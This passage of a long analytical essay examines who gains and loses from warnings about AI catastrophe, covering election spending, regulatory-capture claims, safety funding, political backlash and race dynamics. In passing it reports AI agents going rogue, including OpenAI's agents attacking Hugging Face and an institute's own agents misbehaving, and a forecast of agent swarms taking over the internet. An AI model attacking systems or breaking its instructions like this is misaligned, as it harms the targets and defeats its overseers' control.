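Public First's record is slightly more impressive, because it helped Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, win a seat in Congress. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and nobody can tell how many of the candidates Public First backed would have won without its help.

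Super PACs are also only part of the industry's spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mainly to Republicans. For 2024, Meta disclosed about $24 million in federal lobbying on all subjects, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The safety movement has far fewer resources than the industry, even if it outspent the industry in this particular contest.

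Some of the industry's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Are the warnings a way to get favourable rules?

Economists have long suspected companies of wanting regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, accused some AI companies of seeking regulation by stoking fear of extinction, so that they could avoid competing with open-source models.

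The argument has three premises: that warnings lead to costly rules, that large firms can bear the costs while small ones can't, and that firms issue the warnings for this reason.

The first premise is only partly true so far. Warnings helped produce the state laws on catastrophic risk, but publishing plans and reporting incidents, as those laws require, costs little for a company that spends billions on computing. The federal law that Amodei proposes would cost companies much more because it would let the government block a model's training or release.

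Existing laws give little support to the second premise. The revenue thresholds in the three state laws spare small developers most of the duties, and SB 1047 would have exempted models that were cheaper to train. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has almost no duties under any of these laws.

These thresholds don't remove the problem entirely, because legislators can lower them. The part of Ng's complaint that still deserves attention is that some rules favour certain business models, whatever a company's size. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't switch off the copies, so a strict kill switch law could shut out open models while barely affecting OpenAI or Anthropic.

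The third premise is about motive, and the best evidence of motive is how companies responded when legislators proposed rules. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to require licences for the most powerful models. Licensing is a familiar way to keep competitors out, although he also said the rules should spare smaller companies. But a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they already followed European or federal ones. OpenAI's president then helped to fund the campaign against Bores.

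This is very hard to explain if OpenAI gave its warnings to get costly regulation. A better explanation is that its leaders wanted to look responsible and preferred one weak national rule to several stronger state ones. Those motives are also self-interested, but they are nearly the opposite of what Ng described.

Anthropic fits the argument better. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, endorsed SB 53, and paid for a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Anthropic already published safety plans, so a law requiring them costs it little and costs its less careful competitors more. But such laws bind other large companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, so they don't do much to protect Anthropic from small firms.

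Support for these laws is also weak evidence of a selfish motive, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would support them too. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it accepted restrictions that hurt it more than its rivals. The delay in training its next model is one such restriction, since no competitor had to follow. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security and similar work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

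Anthropic lost time, but the loss was limited because it continued smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up "some (but far from all)" of that time. He accepts a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors if the restriction applies to Anthropic alone, but wants a wait of at least 60 days for the whole industry. The difference might be a way to slow rivals down, or it might reflect how much a company loses by being careful when nobody else is.

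Mowshowitz raises another objection to the capture argument in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He argues that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and that the most worried employees would not have to resign before speaking. This counts against a coordinated campaign, but less against executives using the warnings selectively, since a company might well want its chief executive to discuss extinction and everyone else to keep quiet.

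In autumn 2026, Amodei and Altman proposed agreements to slow AI development. These deserve more suspicion than the state laws, because competition law normally forbids such deals between rivals. Slower progress would let each company earn money from its current models for longer. It would also give smaller developers time to catch up, unless the agreement limited them too. Whether such a deal protects the public or the incumbents would depend on who can join, who sets the limits and who can inspect the results.

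### Is the talk of doom advertising?

Some critics make a different accusation, that companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products seem powerful. Companies could benefit from this even if no law passed. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that promotes a technology by accepting the industry's claims about it and turning them into warnings. Critics often cite OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model for months because of possible misuse, and newspapers around the world covered a system that few people would otherwise have heard of.

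Whether fear helps to sell AI depends on the audience, and it seems to be bad advertising to the public. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that the companies say will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and oil, spent decades playing down the risks of their products, which suggests that they didn't expect fear to attract customers.

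Warnings that AI could transform or destroy the world may attract investors and recruits. An investor might conclude that the technology will be profitable, and a researcher might want to work where the stakes are highest. But Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast, which is a simpler reason to buy its shares, and there is no good evidence of how much the warnings added to the company's appeal.

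Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 makes it harder to ignore the question of who gains from the warnings. It raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and said its purpose was to hold Anthropic to a higher standard of safety.

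The essay couldn't have increased what Anthropic raised, because the company had already sold the shares. Investors could also have learned of the delayed start to training before they bought, because Anthropic's October filing mentioned it. Such a delay would normally put investors off, though some may have seen it as a sign of good management.

Anthropic may still have gained from the announcement. Its founders and employees had an interest in the share price, and it sells mostly to businesses, which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. But losing six weeks of training and reassigning over 100 specialists would be an expensive way to get publicity.

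These motives don't settle whether AI is dangerous, though people argue as if they did. In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. The bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were mistaken about alcohol. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023 and cast the executives who wanted regulation as bootleggers. By the same reasoning, his own investments in AI don't show that his case against regulation is wrong.

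A speaker's motive matters more when people have to take the speaker's word. Hugging Face's records and METR's transcripts are evidence of what OpenAI's agents did, whoever benefits from the story. When a chief executive says a future model will be dangerous, outsiders have much less to check, so it is reasonable to discount the claim somewhat if it helps his company.

The same caution should apply to the organisations that check AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of whose scientists helped to investigate OpenAI's attack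 on Hugging Face. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. They can't profit from it personally, but their giving can still grow if Anthropic does well. There is no sign that these financial ties affected the investigation, but it would be better if such work had other sources of money.

### Did alarm move research money?

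Philanthropic funding for AI safety has increased greatly. The table uses Coefficient's own figures for Coefficient and estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin* for the other funders.

| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
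| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

These add up to slightly under $500 million in 2025 and about $1.7 billion in 2026. The totals are rough, because some grants may appear twice and several of the 2026 figures are guesses. Longview's, for example, is double its total for the first half of the year. Coefficient also counts commitments, which it may pay out over several years.

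Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, and its annual commitments will have grown about sixfold by 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million to more than $150 million over the same period. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, the month after the Hugging Face attack became public.

Coefficient's stated reasons for spending more are rapid progress in AI capabilities, the AI companies' revenue and its staff's own experience of using the technology, rather than the attack. It also wants organisations to be ready for the new philanthropic money it expects. It had already more than doubled its spending in 2025, before any of the break-ins. Its leaders had feared AI for years, and the change was mostly that they expected the danger sooner. Public alarm may have mattered more to newer donors, but the bulletin doesn't record their reasons.

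The OpenAI Foundation shows how unreliable the comparison can be. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Most of the promised money is for health, jobs and communities. The foundation also had far more to give after a restructuring gave it a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion.

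There is no comparable series for work on present harms. The closest figure comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The coalition committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its joint fund has been slow to award money. In May 2026 it awarded $8 million and reserved another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Humanity AI (2026) opened that call in September.

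The AI safety funders in the table therefore expect to give about 17 times Humanity AI's yearly average. That exaggerates the gap, because the ten foundations also make grants separately, and Humanity AI covers subjects such as education and the arts as well as harm. Some AI safety money also goes to present harms, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes protecting young users. Even so, it would be much harder to dispute now that the Alignment camp has more money than its critics than it was in 2024, when Bristow and colleagues noted that some people in the camp disputed it.

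A large gap doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Tuna and Moskovitz were never likely to spend their fortune on fighting biased hiring software. If AI safety displaced anything in their giving, it was more likely global health, which has received the largest share so far. But their giving to global health is growing too. Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to the charities and programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The warnings also evidently didn't prevent foundations from creating Humanity AI, a big new fund for other concerns, more than two years after the extinction statement.

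Government money has a clearer connection to the warnings, at least in Britain, where Sunak's initial £100 million paid for the taskforce that became AISI. The US Congress set aside far less for the American institute, up to $10 million in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the British one was a starting sum for several years and the American one was for a single year. No consistent yearly series covers both institutes.

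Public research money now comes partly from the industry. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds independent researchers, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't affect which projects are chosen.

All of this is small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, which Tuna puts at "hundreds of billions of dollars". Anthropic's share offering alone raised over 45 times as much as the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. The companies also do a great deal of safety research, but they don't publish budgets that would show the total, and it is often unclear whether a project makes a model safer, more useful or both.

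## When does alarm work against the people who raise it?

Warnings of AI catastrophe can backfire in several ways. Politicians can campaign against them. Governments can decide they must build such a powerful technology first. The public can stop believing the warnings if nothing happens, conclude that they are a trick, or decide there is no point in acting. The political backlash of 2025 is the best-known example, but it mostly had other causes. There is better evidence that fear of AI has encouraged people to build it, since OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly because of that fear.

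### The turn from safety to opportunity

Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, but France named the Paris meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting European-style precaution. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

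Vance plainly mocked people who had warned about AI, but they were not his main subject. He made four points: America should stay ahead, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI should be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. His examples included European rules on privacy and online content, and image generators that drew George Washington as black. The title of the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes his target well.

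These positions were also old. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The French hosts had their own reasons for moving on from Bletchley. Most of the summit was about protecting democracies from disinformation and using AI in the public interest, according to The Journal. The warnings gave Vance something to argue against, but he would probably have opposed regulation anyway.

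Three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If anything, the change strengthened its focus on catastrophic risk. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement ten days later, Kyle said these had always been the staff's priorities. He also cited Yoshua Bengio's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said his department dealt elsewhere with the subject he had ruled out, which was a present harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics of the change. Its associate director said in UKAuthority's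 *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be pivoting from safety to national security.

The American institute lost more. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025), Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of control, and "demonstrable" sounds like a way of excluding it. Of the three fears, bioterrorism therefore survived the change of government best, probably because it fits the usual work of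 security agencies.

### Fear-mongering and the fight over state laws

The clearest attack on the warnings themselves came from David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed.

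But the campaign to override state AI laws was already under way. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. When the House voted, no state had a law about catastrophic risk in force, so such laws can't have been the main target. The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 had alarmed investors, though.

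That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, put some states' broadband money at risk, and directed officials to draft a federal law to override conflicting state ones. The order's example of a bad state law was Colorado's law on discrimination, which has nothing to do with extinction. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Congress had not passed a general override by early December 2026.

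Laws on catastrophic AI risk survived partly because of people with other worries. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, was concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy. Her amendment also left California free to pass SB 53. People who fear extinction may need the votes of those worried about present harms, which is a practical reason not to dismiss those harms.

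The more lasting danger is that belief in AI risk becomes a sign of party loyalty. Critch and Krueger (2020) warned of this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, three years before the extinction statement, and gave climate change as the precedent. Polls in September 2026 showed Republicans less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI. But at about the same time, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill on catastrophic risk, so the parties had not divided as they have over climate change.

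### What happens when the disaster doesn't come?

Critch and Krueger also describe a "cry wolf" effect. If people raise too many concerns in the name of preventing extinction, and these turn out to be unreasonable, others may come to see the whole subject as inflammatory and not worth discussing. Critch and Krueger list this among the causes of existential risk, because a society that can't discuss a danger is unlikely to deal with it.

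Their definition depends on whether a concern was unreasonable, not on whether the disaster happened. If someone correctly says there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe will not happen nine times out of ten. A careful listener would not hold that against the speaker, but most listeners will remember only that someone predicted doom and was wrong.

Research on other hazards suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that when a hurricane largely spared coastal residents in the summer of 1996, this had little effect on whether they left for a second one that summer. People may forgive a false alarm if they understand why the forecast was uncertain.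 Both studies involve frequent, familiar hazards, so they are only a rough guide to how people will treat warnings about AI.

### Grey goo

The fear of "grey goo" is a closer comparison. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if the copying got out of control, the machines could consume all life on Earth. The idea reached a wide audience after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton published a thriller about swarming nanomachines in 2002. In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the expression.

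The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In their 2004 report, they found no sign that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that people might breathe in loose nanoparticles.

The alarm hurt Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told him in a published exchange in 2003 that "you and people around you have scared our children". The American government spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but very little on the kind of machine Drexler had proposed. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper explaining that nanoscale manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

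It's less clear that the alarm did wider damage. Smalley thought Drexler's machines were chemically impossible, so he would have opposed Drexler anyway. The fear also led to a useful study of a different hazard that was real. Several early writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had also worried about nanotechnology, but people still took AI seriously a decade later, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became influential.

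Nobody built a machine of the kind Drexler feared, so his warning was never tested. The large difference with AI is that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build the systems people now warn about.

### Telling a false alarm from a disaster averted

If people act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been mistaken or the action may have worked. The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have confused 2000 with 1900, so companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little broke. Countries that had prepared less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that others had already repaired.

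To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need either a comparable place where nobody acted or a way to measure the danger directly. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, scientists measured a decline in the chemicals and, much later, the start of the ozone's recovery. For human extinction, there is no comparable planet, and nobody can directly measure how close AI is to causing it. Records of how often AI agents break their instructions are a partial substitute, at least for the fear of rogue agents.

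GPT-2 is the standard example of crying wolf about AI. When OpenAI finally released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have brought this up ever since. Some of the public is similarly skeptical of the latest warnings. In *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a newspaper's answers to readers reposted by Formosa Deportiva, one reader asked whether AI was any different from earlier technologies that had met with "cries of doom". Another thought it all sounded "too wooly to really take seriously".

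Another test will come between March and September 2027, the deadline for Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. If no takeover happens, he could fairly say that his condition, fast progress without enough safeguards, was not met. Critics could fairly reply that nobody could have disproved his prediction. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade will cause the same argument a little later. People who give such warnings would better protect their credibility by saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

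Saying less also has a drawback, because people who hear only the predictions nobody could mock will underestimate the danger. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists have systematically understated risks to avoid seeming alarmist.

### Danger as a reason to build it first

By September 2026 Vance had a better reply to warnings about AI than Trump, who was calling the concern a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). Vance accepted that the danger might be real and asked why the people warning about it were creating it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said (The Tribune, *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*). If it was too late for that, he wanted them to build defences and give these to the companies that needed them. He also wanted rules that would address the risks and keep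 America ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act" designed for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

Whatever Vance's motives, the question is a good one. AI executives usually answer that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Several OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that AI might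 be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls the decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet".

Fear of a race thus helped to create two of its leading competitors. Google and others would presumably have built powerful AI eventually. But Google held back its own chatbots until ChatGPT pressured it to release them, so AI probably arrived sooner than it would have if nobody had worried about it. I don't know of a stronger case of the warnings defeating their purpose.

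Governments can follow the same reasoning. In May 2025, Vance doubted that America could risk pausing, because China might not pause. In his statement to Parliament that February, Kyle raised the risk that models themselves might become dangerous, then said democracies needed to "maintain our leadership in AI". He may well be right that leading countries have more say over safety, but a rival government can make the same argument.

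According to the theory of securitisation, once an audience accepts that a technology is decisive for survival, secrecy, emergency spending and military control become easier to justify. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort to build one, which the army soon ran in secret. In 1945, after Germany had surrendered without coming close to a bomb, Szilard unsuccessfully petitioned the president not to use America's on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. He had been right that a bomb was possible, but his warning gave him almost no say in how it was used.

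Evidence of anything similar in AI is mixed so far. The renamed British institute began working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised this as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. In the United States, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, The Korea Daily reports. A government that considers AI vital to national defence is unlikely to let a company set conditions on its use. But in 2026 the British institute published a frank account of its own AI agents' misconduct, which a secretive security agency would not usually do.

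People worried about extinction have also argued against a race in national security terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American "Manhattan Project" for AI would provoke China, and that each country would probably sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate. The channel for reporting AI incidents that America and China agreed on in September 2026 depends on both governments thinking the danger is serious.

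Whether alarm backfires depends largely on which danger people hear about. Each country has a strong reason to get AI first if it would give its owner power over everyone else, but gains nothing by getting it first if nobody could control it. Speakers often make both claims at once, as Amodei does when he argues for slowing down and for keeping democracies ahead. These goals are compatible, since a lead gives a country time to be careful. But an official already worried about China can easily accept the argument for staying ahead and ignore the one for slowing down.

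### The warnings as a plot

In September and October 2026, writers of very different politics decided that the "rogue AI" stories were a scheme. They agreed on little except that the public should not believe the stories.

| Source | Supposed purpose of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Ahmadzai, Foreign Policy In Focus | To escape responsibility and get rules that protect the powerful |
| Hussain, The Express Tribune | To get rules that only giant companies can afford |
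| Kyrylenko and Dragu, The New American | Possibly to bring in global control |
| Mint | To sell shares in AI companies |
| OpEdNews | To let AI's owners off the hook for what it does |

On the left, Atal Ahmadzai's *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) claims that corporations are "orchestrating a panic". In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, Hussain (2026) reports an investigation that accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the scares. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026) asks in *The "Rogue AI" Scare* whether the alarm is a "new globalist push", and Dragu (2026) asks in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether it is a scheme for control. Mint's *AI doomsaying* suggests that executives may be raising the alarm to attract buyers for their coming share offerings.

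Some of this is ordinary suspicion of companies with money at stake. But for the alarm to be a plot, the companies must have staged the events or not believe their own warnings. The July attack embarrassed OpenAI too much to look staged. Even Vance, who had no wish to help Amodei, said that everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere and that "it's not about regulatory capture".

Ahmadzai has a stronger point when he complains, as others have, that the word "rogue" blames the machine instead of the company. But he cites "permadeath" as an example of companies romanticising their models, when the word came from the agents' own messages. He also writes that the laboratories promoted a story about autonomous machines rather than addressing their own failures, although OpenAI's report admitted several. OpEdNews' *The Long Con* goes further and argues that if AI is autonomous, its makers "are not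 responsible for its actions". The law doesn't generally excuse companies on that ground, and since January 2026 California has expressly barred them from defending a lawsuit by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

There is no good measure of how many people believe in a plot, and a few articles can't provide one. It is also hard to tell whether the warnings created the distrust. A Plague on Both Houses' *AI Through the Looking Glass*, a blog post, ridicules fear of both AI and climate change, so the writer evidently distrusted public alarms before hearing this one.

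Distrust does not always reduce support for regulation. Ahmadzai objects to rules that serve corporations, so he might well support stricter ones. Readers who fear global control, however, are likely to oppose any international agreement. Distrust is therefore most damaging to international agreements, which are the remedy that people worried about extinction usually want.

### Does believing in doom make people give up?

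People who fully accept the warnings may still see no reason to act if they think the outcome is already settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the main stories about AI all present its future as largely predetermined, which leaves people little to decide. This description fits some of the stories less well than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, predicts extinction if companies continue, but it also asks for an international "off switch", which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

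There is little direct evidence on AI, so the best evidence comes from research on climate change. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages of doom and gloom did the most to make people willing to share information on social media, but they also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting real trees. That resembles the reception of Coxon's posts, which millions of people saw but which barely changed poll results. However, the task took place minutes after the message, and people depressed by it may have been less willing to do something boring without having given up on the climate.

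Other evidence suggests that pessimism doesn't always discourage action. The audience at the Harvard book talk became more pessimistic but also keener on making the risk a global priority. Their estimates assumed that nobody would do much to impede the companies, which left open the possibility of doing so. In an extreme case, Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI and should aim to "die with dignity". Some readers found this demoralising, but he campaigned harder over the next few years than he had before.

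People seem more likely to give up if they see no remedy, as Witte's theory of fear appeals would predict. Coxon appears to have noticed this. According to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, which relays The Guardian, he said a week after his resignation that going slower could cut the risk to zero, though it would take radical action. Zero is hard to believe, and he offered no calculation. He also admitted that he found it very difficult to describe specific ways AI might kill everyone and needed to work on explaining this.
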